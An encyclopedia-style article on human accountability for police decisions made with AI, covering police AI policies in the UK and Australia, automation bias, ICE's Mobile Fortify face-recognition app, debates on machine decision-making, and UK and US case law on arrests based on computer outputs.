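# Human accountability for police decisions made with AI

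## Police powers, AI tools and the rule that a person must answer

Human accountability for police decisions made with AI is the principle that when police use artificial intelligence, a person still makes any decision that affects someone's rights, and a person answers for it. Police forces that publish AI policies generally accept this principle. Police use AI to search for suspects, watch streets for wanted people, estimate who may offend or come to harm, and draft documents. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) reports 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system in England and Wales, 27 of them live and about 34 in trials or pilots.

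Police were making decisions that affect people's rights long before they had AI tools. A street stop interferes with a person's freedom of movement, and a search of their pockets, phone or home intrudes on their privacy. Arrest and detention take away their liberty. A charge starts a prosecution, in which the person has the right to a fair trial and to be presumed innocent. The use of force affects bodily integrity and, in extreme cases, the right to life. Police also restrict whole groups. A ban on a march limits freedom of assembly, and a ban on a crowd of football supporters limits their freedom to travel and gather, even if police suspect hardly any of them of wrongdoing.

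The law lets police interfere with most of these rights under certain conditions. *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation*, guidance for forces worldwide from the international police organisation INTERPOL and the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, sets out these conditions. Police need a legal basis and a legitimate goal. The interference must be necessary, meaning that they cannot reach the goal without it. It must also be proportionate, meaning that it is the least intrusive way to reach the goal and that the goal justifies the harm. Somebody has to weigh these conditions in each case.

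*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Lawal and colleagues, 2025) lists facial recognition, risk prediction and large language models (systems that compose text, such as ChatGPT) among the AI now entering policing. Officers receive four kinds of output from these systems. Retrospective facial recognition compares an image from a past event, such as a still from a shop camera, with a database of known faces and returns a list of candidates. Live facial recognition compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist in real time and sends an alert when one looks similar enough. A risk score is a number or grade that estimates, from records about a person, how likely that person is to commit or suffer harm. Generated text, such as a summary of a case file or an answer to an officer's question, can be fluent but false. A face match, an alert or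 a score can also be a false positive, meaning that it wrongly flags a person or object.

These outputs can lead to an arrest or a ban. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the British civil liberties group Liberty, describes how officers did not properly check false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which contributed to a 2025 ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a match in Birmingham.

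### What it means to answer for a decision

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The definition has five parts: who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence.

Suppose an officer arrests a man because his face came top of a candidate list, but he was in another city that day. She has to justify the arrest, including her reliance on the list, to a supervisor and perhaps later to a court or a misconduct panel. The standards are her force's policy and the law of arrest, which depends on her own suspicion. The consequences could range from the man's release to her dismissal. If one of these parts is missing, the others are much less effective, as when an officer explains herself only to a colleague who has no power to act.

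The Scottish Universities Insight Institute's *Principles for accountable policing* (2023) includes the rule that those who hold police to account must be functionally independent of them. A sergeant may do a good job of reviewing a constable's arrest, but is not independent in that sense.

The senior person who chose the software and let officers act on it should also account for the same arrest. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) leaves that choice to each force's chief officer, who answers to a locally elected police and crime commissioner until the government abolishes that post. Different people may well be accountable for the AI's performance and for how police personnel use its output, and the government wants it to be clear who they are.

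Being accountable for a harm is different from causing it. The bad match helped to cause the wrongful arrest, and perhaps the shop's cheap camera did too, but neither can owe the man an explanation. Legal liability overlaps with accountability but is not the same. A court may order a force to pay for what one officer did, even though nobody in its leadership made the decision, and an officer may have to justify a search that broke no law and for which nobody owes compensation. Blame requires the least, since colleagues or newspapers can blame whoever was closest to the mistake without hearing that person's reasons or asking whether they had any real chance to act differently.

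### The human in the loop

Most official assurances rest on having a human in the loop, which means that a person must act before an AI output affects anyone. An officer who must check and confirm a live alert before anybody approaches the person on camera is in the loop. INTERPOL and UNICRI distinguish this from a human "on the loop", who has a say in the system's design and monitors it in use, and a human "in command", who oversees its wider effects and decides when and how to use it. They accept that human intervention in every decision may be too burdensome in some settings, but for police work they generally advise against systems that decide and act without human supervision.

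Definitions of "human-in-the-loop" vary. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines it in its *Data ethics* guidance as "the process of combining machine and human intelligence to inform decision making". An officer who glances at a score after a system has already acted on it might satisfy that definition. The College's *Data ethics principles* (2025) are stricter. They require a human to make the final decision wherever there is a risk that it will affect an individual, a group or a community.

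Being in the loop is different from being accountable. A control-room operator may have to click "confirm" on every alert without ever having to justify a decision to anyone, while a chief constable who sees none of the alerts still answers for the system.

Having a person in the loop is a safeguard only if that person checks the tool's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, can weaken that check. Northumbria University researchers interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers, overseers and technology vendors between May 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that the human in the loop often exists in name only. Interviews cannot show how many errors people miss, but these did bring out a problem that better software may make worse. As a tool approaches perfect accuracy, people may stop checking it and miss the rare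 error. The danger grows when forces link tools. A mistake in an automatic transcript can pass into an automatic summary, and the officer who reads the summary may never open the transcript.

### Who the published promises bind

Police leaders in Australia and New Zealand and elsewhere put shared AI principles in writing in 2023. The joint Australian and New Zealand police agency, ANZPAA (2023), issued its set first, in July, but lets only police employees download the document. Individual Australian forces have been more open, and their wording differs on who is accountable.

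Victoria Police (2024) published an ethics framework under which AI should never exercise police powers or responsibilities alone, and every process involving AI must have a human decision-maker. This rule is about as broad as it can be, but it leaves the human decision-maker unidentified. Victoria Police as an organisation "remains responsible" for decisions informed by AI, including when an outside vendor supplies the product. This helps people seeking compensation, because a police force has money and continues to exist after individual officers leave, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know which officer looked at the evidence and what that officer concluded.

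The Australian Federal Police's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, by contrast, says responsibility "will always remain with an individual AFP appointee", a term that covers the force's officers and staff. It requires a person to review machine-produced material before anyone uses it in an operational decision, and a person to remain accountable for any decision that affects individuals' rights. The force revised the statement in October 2026, after launching a new AI strategy. The revision added a commitment to embed human judgement where rights, freedoms, safety and public trust are at stake, according to *Australian Federal Police* (2026) by APS AI Tracker, a site that follows changes in Australian agencies' AI statements.

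An individual is therefore responsible, but answers to an overseer rather than to the person affected by the decision. The Australian Federal Police withhold detailed descriptions of their AI uses to protect sensitive capabilities, and point instead to oversight bodies, such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman, that have access to classified information. The person affected may never learn that there was anything to ask about.

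The founding text in the United Kingdom is the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023), which all the council's members endorsed that September. Everyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give its principles "due regard", a fairly soft obligation because a force can consider a principle and still depart from it. UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* summarised the covenant as saying that AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, and that chief constables and police and crime commissioners have the duty to uphold these principles. Alex Murray, the council's lead on AI, promised the public more plainly in *Policing will always use Artificial Intelligence responsibly* (2024) that matters such as violent disorder and domestic abuse will always need a trained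 human officer to make the final decisions.

The College of Policing has since incorporated the covenant into its professional guidance (*Deciding when to use AI*, 2025), which binds both chief constables and individual officers and staff. Under *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), chief constables are "responsible and accountable" for the technologies they buy and authorise, and must equip and support the people who use them. Officers and staff must still follow the law and professional standards, and use professional judgement to decide when to follow an AI recommendation and when to depart from it. The College's Copilot course sums up the individual's responsibility in the slogan "Use. Check. Own." Some forces have written local versions of the guidance. In their *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026), Surrey Police and Sussex Police ask project teams to establish individual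 responsibility from the outset and to keep human challenge in every use of AI, with enough training for staff to spot errors.

INTERPOL and UNICRI also tend to place accountability on individuals. They want forces to have processes that clearly determine who is accountable for AI-related decisions, and they regard the personnel who use a system as ultimately responsible for decisions made with its help. They consider managers accountable both for deploying a system too early and for missing an opportunity to use one. Police forces are not required to follow this advice.

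Critics want stricter rules. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition to the UK government, calls for "a named, accountable human" behind every AI-assisted decision and clear consequences for misuse. Requiring a "named" human is stricter than the Australian Federal Police's "individual", because outsiders must be able to find out who the person is. Consequences are the last part of the definition of accountability, and the police statements mostly leave them to existing discipline and law. Cardoso argues that the chiefs have yet to keep the covenant's promise of transparent, accountable and responsible use, and that voluntary arrangements are failing. She wants legislation and a regulator with real power.

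### Why it has to be a person

Statutes typically confer police powers on a constable or an officer, not on equipment. Improving Police's *The Future of Policing and the Policing Covenant* (2026), a blog's draft code of duties for officers, calls the powers to detain, search, arrest and use force "extraordinary grants of authority, held in public trust". One argument is therefore that an officer who let software decide would be delegating a power without permission. This seems right as an account of current law, but it can't settle what the law ought to be, since a legislature could rewrite the statutes.

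INTERPOL and UNICRI give a reason that would still hold after such a rewrite. Police have authority over everyone else by the nature of their job, and complicated systems that most people do not understand could widen that imbalance. Clear lines of individual accountability are a way to compensate for it.

People must also be able to challenge a decision, and for that they need reasons they can dispute. A similarity score gives them little to dispute because it estimates how alike two faces are, not whether an arrest was necessary or a phone call would have been enough. Only someone who considered those questions can defend the answers. But a human decision-maker does not guarantee a fair challenge, because a man who never learns that software picked him out cannot dispute that choice, however conscientious the officer was. INTERPOL and UNICRI therefore tie the right to contest a decision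 to transparency and explainability, and Liberty wants police to notify everyone affected by an AI-assisted decision.

Finally, nobody can sanction a machine. A force can withdraw a faulty tool, but the tool loses nothing, whereas an officer can lose her job and a force can lose money and public trust. Cardoso concludes that both the decision and the liability must rest with a human. The argument may show only that whoever answers must have something to lose, and that could be an organisation. The case for an individual rests more on the need for reasons, because only the officer knows what she took into account. She can explain why she trusted an alert, but probably not why her force bought the system, who chose its settings or why she had half a minute to decide. The chief constable has to answer for those choices.

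## Assisting a decision and making one

Police leaders usually call AI an enabler to reconcile its use with the rule that a person decides. The software searches, sorts and suggests, and an officer chooses what to do. Ron Winch (2026), a former police superintendent, takes this position in *Who governs the algorithm?*. He wants a human in the decision-making loop and warns officers against retreating into "the computer says no". The distinction between supporting decisions and making them is fairly new. Sampson observes in *Should police AI have discretion?* that nobody had to ask which of these police software was doing when it was only capable of support.

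Forces usually point to an officer's signature or click as evidence that a tool only assists decisions. A signature identifies someone whom a supervisor or court can question, but it doesn't show what the officer knew or whether she could have refused to sign. In February 2026 a federal judge in Oregon, Mustafa Kasubhai, examined warrantless arrests by officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police. The law required the officers to assess whether each person was likely to escape before they could get a warrant. According to Courthouse News' *ICE blocked from warrantless arrests in Oregon*, the judge found that officers filled in their records with copied and pasted language instead of making this assessment, and cited information they had obtained only after the arrest.

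A police decision can be divided into four steps: whom police look at, what information reaches the officer, what she infers from it, and what she does. The Oregon operations used software in most of these steps. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony about Elite, an app that maps people with an "immigration nexus". That term could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and it could include people who had since become citizens. Officers went to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich", ran the number plates of vehicles there through a database, and used a second app to compare faces with government records.

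By the time an officer in such an operation considers an arrest, software has already helped to narrow the search from a whole state to a few people in a car park. She may consider the arrest carefully but have had no part in the steps that led to it.

### Finding where the decision happens

Five questions help to locate the decision:

- Would the person have acted differently if the output had been different?
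- Could they have departed from the output?
- Did they have other information?
- Did they have time to use it?
- Would departing from the output have cost them anything?

A yes to the first question shows only that the output affected the decision, as a good tip from a witness might. The other four show whether the person could do more than pass the output on. If not, the tool in effect made the decision, regardless of who signed it. The European Union's highest court reasoned similarly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Counting how often officers override the tool is not enough to tell who is making the decisions, because a low rate could mean that officers defer to the tool or that the tool is usually right.

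A number-plate camera reads a passing plate, finds it on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles, and sends an alert to a patrol car. The alert matters because the officer would otherwise have let the car go by, but she can ignore it. She can also read the plate herself, see whether the make and colour fit, and ask the control room whether the entry is still current. She can usually follow the car for a minute while she does this. She would face little consequence for ignoring the alert unless the car later turned out to have been carrying a kidnapped child. The decision to stop the car is therefore hers, although whoever put it on the list decided that police should look for it.

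Officers can also fail to use these opportunities. Biometric Update describes one of the Oregon operations, in which officers saw a man get into a white van, ran its plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming that the driver was the owner, so they treated a record about the vehicle as grounds to suspect the man driving it. Another ICE officer testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Orders like that give officers a reason not to let a van go.

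A ranked list of faces limits an investigator's choices more than it seems to. She submits an image of a suspect and gets back a list of people who look like him. She can reject all of them, and she usually has days to decide, but she can't choose a man who isn't on the list, even if he is the offender. She may also have little evidence besides the image she submitted, and if she has none, her own comparison only reassesses the same evidence. Rejecting everyone may leave her with no suspect, which is a problem when a victim and a supervisor are waiting.

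The software largely determines whom the investigator considers, and she decides whether to pursue them. If she arrests the top candidate without looking for other evidence, the software has also made the identification. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, is suing a detective who he alleges relied only on a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to dismiss the case, because the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

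With an automatic speeding penalty, there may be no person to apply the questions to. A camera measures the speed, a computer reads the plate, and the owner gets a fine in the post. Even when a clerk approves each notice, as in some systems, the machine makes the decision by all five tests. The clerk can reject a blurred photograph, but he has a few seconds for each, knows nothing else about the journey, and cannot excuse a driver who was rushing to hospital.

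Yet few people would call the speeding fine the most worrying of the three. The rule is exact, the machine measures the one fact the rule depends on, the penalty is small, and a driver can still dispute it in court. The enabler claim tends to confuse where a decision is made with whether it is acceptable to make it there, as if any decision were safe with a person at the end of it.

### A face match against a birth certificate

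The hardest recent case is Mobile Fortify, the phone app that ICE officers use to scan faces. The technology news site 404 Media revealed its existence in June 2025. According to an internal privacy analysis, summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, an officer photographs a person and the app sends the picture to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a larger database. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports from the same document that people cannot decline a scan, and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

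Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes a statement about the app by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. Thompson said ICE officials had told "us" that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. An officer, he said, "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is a foreigner.

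This account of what officials told lawmakers comes from an opponent of the app who has sponsored a bill on it, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, and not from the text of an order. But it is specific and on the record, and the government has not answered it directly. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both agencies, first said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* reports that DHS later told the *Washington Post* that the app had "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. Limits on how long the department keeps a photograph do not determine whether officers may trust a match over a passport.

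In a letter opposing the app, a coalition including the privacy group EPIC (2025) argued that treating a match as definitive contradicts the most recent known face recognition policy of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). That policy may no longer offer much protection. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED found records showing that DHS approved the app after removing department-wide limits on the technology.

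If Thompson's account is right, an officer with a match formally keeps a choice, since he is allowed but not required to ignore the birth certificate. But calling the match "definitive" gives him no reason to weigh other evidence against it. He has such evidence, quite possibly in his hand, and is allowed to treat it as worthless. If he trusts the document over the app, he could end up releasing someone whom his own agency's system has marked as deportable, and having to explain why. In one respect this looks more like a machine decision than the speeding fine does, because the ICE officer can set aside contrary evidence that the speeding clerk doesn't have.

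In November 2025, CBP launched a related app, Mobile Identify, for local police who help enforce immigration law. Most police tools leave the officer to decide what to do about a match, but this app displays an instruction after a scan, either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go.

In the Oregon case, an officer photographed the lead plaintiff, known as M-J-M-A-, and the facial recognition app returned only a "similar person". The officer was not sure it was her, and a second search returned someone else. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, apparently about the same arrest, cites a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different names for a detained woman and that both were wrong. Judge Kasubhai wrote that an image search could not definitively establish who someone was, and that nothing short of fingerprinting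 would provide certainty.

This is strong evidence against calling a match definitive, but it doesn't show that a match determined what officers did. The woman was already in custody, and two conflicting results did not lead to her release. If officers would have held her whatever the app returned, they made the decision themselves. The judge's order fits that reading. It leaves the app in use but bars ICE from making warrantless arrests in Oregon without individually assessing escape risk, and it requires regular reports of the specific facts behind each arrest. ICE maintained that the arrests were individual cases and not part of any policy.

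In Minneapolis in December 2025, ICE officers chased and handcuffed Mubashir Hussen, a US citizen who had run when he saw them. He told them repeatedly that he was a citizen, and his employer held a copy of his passport card against the windscreen of their car, but the officers ignored it. They tried and failed to scan his face in the car, then forced him to undergo a scan at an ICE office. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026), in which the judge found Hussen's account credible. The judge concluded that the agencies had probably maintained unconstitutional policies on stops and arrests, but refused an injunction, partly because the agencies had since scaled down their operation. The officers ignored Hussen's proof of citizenship before they had any face match to weigh against it. His case therefore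 supports the claim that officers disregard such proof, but it leaves open how far the app is the reason.

Illinois and Chicago brought the most direct challenge, a lawsuit against what the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls a "Biometric Scanning Policy". It alleges more than 100,000 uses of the app in the field. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit around the start of December 2026 because the plaintiffs had filed too late and had not established standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own. They have until 1 February to refile. None of these rulings settles whether an officer may lawfully trust a match over a birth certificate. In a separate lawsuit, described in *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*, the Lawyers'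 Committee for Civil Rights Under Law seeks ICE's records on the app, which might at least show what the agency told its officers.

### Meaningful human control

The five questions concern one person at one moment. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written mainly with weapons and self-driving cars in mind, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider the whole arrangement of people and machines. They argue that a person can operate a system without having meaningful control of it, and that people can have meaningful control of a system that no one is operating at the time. In their account, meaningful control depends on two conditions.

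They call one of them tracking, which requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can check this by imagining different facts. Suppose the reason for detaining a woman is that she has no right to be in the country. If she turns out to have a genuine American birth certificate, the outcome should change. An arrangement that lets officers disregard the certificate does not track the reason for detention.

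The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They could be the officer on the street, an engineer, or the official who approved the purchase.

A speed camera can meet both conditions with no human in the loop. It responds to speed, and the official who authorised it understands what it does. It doesn't respond to a driver's reason for speeding, such as an emergency trip to hospital, which is a good reason to let drivers appeal to a human. Mobile Fortify, used as Thompson describes, meets the conditions less well, even though a person is present at every scan.

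Tracing is a fairly weak requirement, though. One well-informed official in a distant headquarters could satisfy it without having to explain herself to anyone. This kind of control may be necessary for accountability, but a wrongly arrested man also needs somebody he can question.

Even one such person may be hard to find in an ordinary investigation. In *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, Brandner and Louban (2024) draw on interviews with German police investigators, data analysts and other specialists from two research projects, one on organised crime data and one on detecting faked identities in video. They found so many people making connected decisions that they write of "humans in the loops". An investigator asks a prosecutor for permission to seize a phone. Digital forensics staff extract the contents, analysts filter them, and software may transcribe or translate the messages. Analysts and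 investigators pass the results back and forth until they find something useful, which may then support an arrest warrant.

Brandner and Louban ask who in this process could oversee the AI. Investigators often don't know enough about how the systems work, and analysts may not know enough about the case to see why an error matters. An automatic translation could misread slang in a language that neither of them speaks. In the interviews, both individual and organisational responsibility often appeared unclear. This is qualitative research from one country and cannot show how common the problem is, but it suggests that tracing could fail without anyone being careless, because each person understands only part of what they would need to know. Brandner and Louban suggest dedicated roles that combine both kinds of expertise, but warn that forces might also need wider structural changes.

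### The case for letting machines decide

Two American law professors give reasons to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that moving a decision from an officer to a machine is a loss.

Elizabeth Joh's *Discretionless Policing* (2007) starts from the fact that traffic law is so detailed that almost every driver breaks some part of it, so officers can choose whom to stop. The US Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a stop based on a real traffic violation is constitutional even if the officer had another motive. An officer can therefore use a broken tail light as a pretext for investigating a driver, and may pick drivers by race. Courts have found it very hard to police motives. A machine that detects violations applies the same threshold to every car, and doesn't select drivers on a hunch or use violations as a pretext for a search. Joh concludes that automated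 enforcement could remove the opportunity for abuse, which judges have mostly failed to control.

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) makes a more general argument. If people have a right to a human decision, Huq reasons, something about human decisions must justify it. He considers four candidates:

- Accuracy. Machines predict some things better than people do, so accuracy gives no general reason to prefer a person.
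- Taking part and receiving reasons. Human officials often decide without hearing from the person affected, and their own reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's.
- Treatment as an individual. People also judge individuals by generalising from others who seem similar.
- Harm to others beyond the person concerned. This may justify restricting particular systems, but not a general right.

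Huq finds none of them sufficient and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that meets standards of accuracy, fair procedure, privacy and equality. He accepts limits to what machines can decide, but derives them from the technology rather than from a principle that humans must make the decision.

Much of Joh's argument is persuasive. Defenders of human decision-making often compare a flawed machine with an ideal officer, and the officers in Oregon and Minneapolis were not ideal. But the argument works best where the rule is exact and a sensor can measure the fact it depends on, as with speeding. It is weaker for deciding whether a man reaching into his jacket gives grounds for a search, where a machine that answered the same way every time could be consistently wrong.

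Automation also tends to move discretion to whoever chooses which streets get cameras, what threshold triggers a penalty and who goes on a list. A camera that treats all passing drivers alike still produces unequal results if the police put most of the cameras in one neighbourhood. Judge Kasubhai found that ICE targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there. Apps and plate checks did not prevent that choice and made it easier to carry out. A written threshold may be easier to audit than an officer's hunch, which supports Joh's argument, but only if outsiders can see the threshold.

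Discretion also allows an officer to be merciful, for example by letting the hospital driver go with a warning. Sampson quotes Lord Scarman, the judge who investigated the 1981 Brixton riots, describing discretion as "the art of suiting action to circumstance". Sampson suggests that AI could still advise an officer on less intrusive alternatives or flag bias in a force's decisions before it becomes habitual. AI would then be checking officers' decisions without having the power to stop anyone, which would give a force some of the consistency that Joh wants.

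Huq's argument is harder to answer, because Huq asks what a human adds and doesn't accept a bad human decision as the answer. The best reply is that when police use force or take away someone's liberty, a later review comes too late to prevent the harm. A court can cancel a speeding fine months later and put the driver back roughly where he was, but it can't give back a night in a cell or the time Hussen spent in handcuffs and shackles. That makes a stronger case for having a person who can look at the birth certificate first and has the authority to act on it. An app that returned two wrong names for one woman would also be unlikely to pass Huq's own test.

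## The arresting officer's own suspicion

Arrest law in the United Kingdom required a human decision-maker long before police had AI. A constable who arrests someone without a warrant must personally suspect them of an offence, on grounds that a reasonable person would accept. If she doesn't, the arrest is unlawful, even if a colleague had strong grounds that he never shared with her.

Courts treat every imprisonment as unlawful until the person responsible justifies it. They test an arrest with three questions, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Castorina v Chief Constable of Surrey* (1988) and repeated in *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Raissi* (2008):

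1. Did the arresting officer actually suspect that this person was guilty of the offence?
2. If so, did the officer have reasonable cause for the suspicion? A judge decides this objectively, so the officer's own confidence in the grounds is not enough.
3. If so, did the officer use the discretion to arrest rationally? The power permits an arrest but leaves the officer free not to make one.

The officer must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary, according to a 2017 High Court judgment. It may not be necessary if the person would come to the station voluntarily for an interview.

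The threshold for the second question is low. In *Parker v Chief Constable of the Hampshire Constabulary* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld an arrest by an officer who was suspicious but uncertain. An officer's grounds can come from an informer, an anonymous call or a colleague, and they can turn out to be wrong. Judges consider only what the officer knew when she made the arrest. They do not ask what else she could have checked first. UK Police Law Blog's *Unlawful arrest* quotes *Castorina* on this point. An officer can therefore act lawfully on information that one phone call would have disproved, if it gave her reasonable grounds.

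### Orders and assumptions

The leading case on whose suspicion counts is *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Police arrested Gerard O'Hara at his home in Londonderry in December 1985 over a murder and released him without charge 16 days later. The Irish Times' *Arresting officer must have formed genuine suspicion in his own mind* reports that the arresting detective based his suspicion on a briefing he had attended at 5.30 that morning. O'Hara's barrister chose not to question him about the briefing's contents. The trial judge called the evidence scanty but inferred that the detective had heard enough to justify his suspicion, and O'Hara lost the case.

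The Lords also rejected the police's broader argument that a superior's order to arrest is enough by itself. Parliament had given the power to a constable with reasonable grounds, so the decision belonged to that constable and not to anyone senior. Lord Steyn said that the arresting officer "is held accountable". Everyone accepted that a bare request from an officer of equal rank would not be enough, and he asked how "the badge of the superior officer" could make a difference. The constable needs some basis for the order, such as an informer's report.

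This protection depends on the wording of the statute. An earlier law in Northern Ireland let a constable arrest anyone he suspected of being a terrorist and did not mention reasonable grounds. In 1984 the Lords held that a superior's instruction could supply that suspicion. If Parliament let police arrest anyone a system flagged, *O'Hara* would not stop them.

In *Raissi*, the arresting detective had some information but relied on his superiors for the rest. Ten days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Metropolitan Police arrested Mohamed Raissi because the FBI had implicated his brother Lotfi. Nothing from the FBI implicated Mohamed. The detective knew that the brothers were close, lived fairly near each other and had access to each other's homes. He also thought highly of a senior officer on the case, who had a higher security clearance and might have known more. Police held Mohamed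 for four and a half days and released him without charge.

The trial judge found that the detective had acted honestly and professionally but ruled the arrest unlawful, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Being a suspect's close brother was not enough to justify arresting the man, and the detective could not make up for that by assuming that his superiors had good grounds. The judges said they could understand why some people might want the law to allow this, given how modern police operations work, but it did not. An officer makes much the same assumption if he arrests a man in the belief that software must have flagged him for a good reason.

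### When the grounds come from a computer

*Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Police* (2001) is the closest British case to an arrest on an AI alert, and the police won. Officers stopped a car because its windscreen was damaged. A routine check of the police computer produced a warning that the occupant might have a gun. Because of that warning, police arrested and handcuffed a passenger, searched him roughly and took him to a station, but they found no weapon.

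According to Law Gazette's *Tort*, a short report of the case, the trial judge awarded the passenger £10,000 because the force had not shown that whoever made the entry had reasonable grounds for it. The Court of Appeal overturned the award. It asked whether the arresting officer had acted reasonably in relying on the entry, not whether the person who typed it had reasonable grounds. The court held that an officer can never be a "mere conduit" for someone else, but that a computer entry is likely to justify an arrest, depending on the circumstances. The judges saw no reason why information that could justify suspicion when it came from a member of the public should stop doing so once it was on a computer.

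*Hough* differs from the other two cases because the entry gave the officer a fact to consider rather than an order to follow, but the distinction is thin. The officers in *Hough* knew no more about the evidence behind the warning than the detective in *Raissi* knew about his superiors' evidence. They also had little time to find out, because there might have been a gun. The passenger did not appear at the appeal and had no lawyer there, so nobody argued his side.

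### A match of 0.82

British courts do not appear to have ruled on whether a face match can justify an arrest, so these cases apply only by analogy. Suppose a constable is standing near a man at a railway station when her phone displays "match, 0.82" and nothing else. Arresting him looks unlawful, because she doesn't know what offence he might have committed and so can hardly suspect him of it. She could guess that he must be wanted for something, but the court rejected that assumption in *Raissi*.

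The 82% figure doesn't help her either, because it is a similarity score, not the probability that the man is the offender. The software ranks candidates by score, as the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) explains, so somebody will usually come top even if the offender's photograph isn't in the database.

The arrest becomes more defensible, though still doubtful, if the message adds "wanted for robbery". The force would cite *Hough*, where a short computer warning was enough. The man's lawyer could reply that a person had presumably connected that warning with the car for some reason, whereas software has only found that two pictures look alike. According to *Julie Ann Clarke v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* (2000), a case note from LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, an officer doesn't need first-hand knowledge if it was reasonable to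 rely on the source. It therefore matters what the arresting officer knows about the software. If she was trained to treat a match only as a lead, she will struggle to explain why she treated it as an identification.

If the phone also shows an image of the robber, the officer can compare the faces and explain to a court what she saw. The arrest is probably lawful, given the low threshold, if the image is sharp and both men have the same unusual scar. But if the robber is a blurred figure in a cap, her comparison adds little to the software's.

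Two earlier cases suggest how the arguments might go. One is *Chief Constable of the Police Service for Northern Ireland v Smith* (2019), decided by the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland. Police had found a badly injured woman and a message on her phone asking whether she had managed to "get rid of Conor". They arrested Conor Smith, who was at her friend's house, and held him for ten hours before establishing that she had jumped from a window on hearing a fire alarm. The court held that a common first name and his presence in that house did not justify suspecting him, and upheld damages of £3,550. A face fits fewer people than a first name does, but a blurred face may still fit too many to justify suspecting one of them.

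The police would prefer to rely on LCCSA's *Cumming & Ors v Chief Constable of Northumbria Police* (2003), about council staff who monitored security camera recordings. The court held that if only a few people could have committed an offence, police may in principle have reasonable grounds to suspect each of them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a candidate list. The list also offers a few names, but they are the people in a database who look most like the image, not the only people who could have committed the robbery.

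Finally, suppose that independent evidence corroborates the match. For example, the robber may have driven off in a car registered to this man, or a shopkeeper who knows him may have named him before anyone ran the search. An arrest now looks lawful if it is also necessary. But under *O'Hara*, this evidence can justify the constable's decision only if she knows about it when she arrests him.

### Probable cause and other people's knowledge

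Police in the United States need probable cause to make an arrest. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described this as reasonable grounds for belief, which require more than mere suspicion but less than the evidence needed to make out a case. As in Britain, an officer can rely on what other people tell her. The main difference is that American courts also consider what those people knew.

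The Supreme Court developed this approach, the collective knowledge doctrine, in two cases. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), an officer arrested two burglary suspects after hearing a police radio bulletin about a warrant. The court said he was entitled to assume the warrant was sound, but it held the arrest unconstitutional because the sheriff who obtained the warrant had not shown probable cause. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the court applied similar reasoning to a brief stop based on a "wanted" flyer from another police department. The stop was lawful because the department that issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion, even though the officers who made the stop did not know the details.

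This could reverse the results in both *Raissi* and *Hough*. Mohamed Raissi's arrest might have been lawful in the United States if the detective's superiors had enough evidence against Raissi. Lord Steyn saw a strong argument for letting officers rely on what colleagues know, but thought the statute's wording ruled it out. In *Hough*, by contrast, an American court could have asked what the firearm warning was based on. It could ask the same about a face match. If a similarity score was the only evidence anyone in the chain had, passing it from an analyst to a detective to a patrol officer would not turn it into probable cause.

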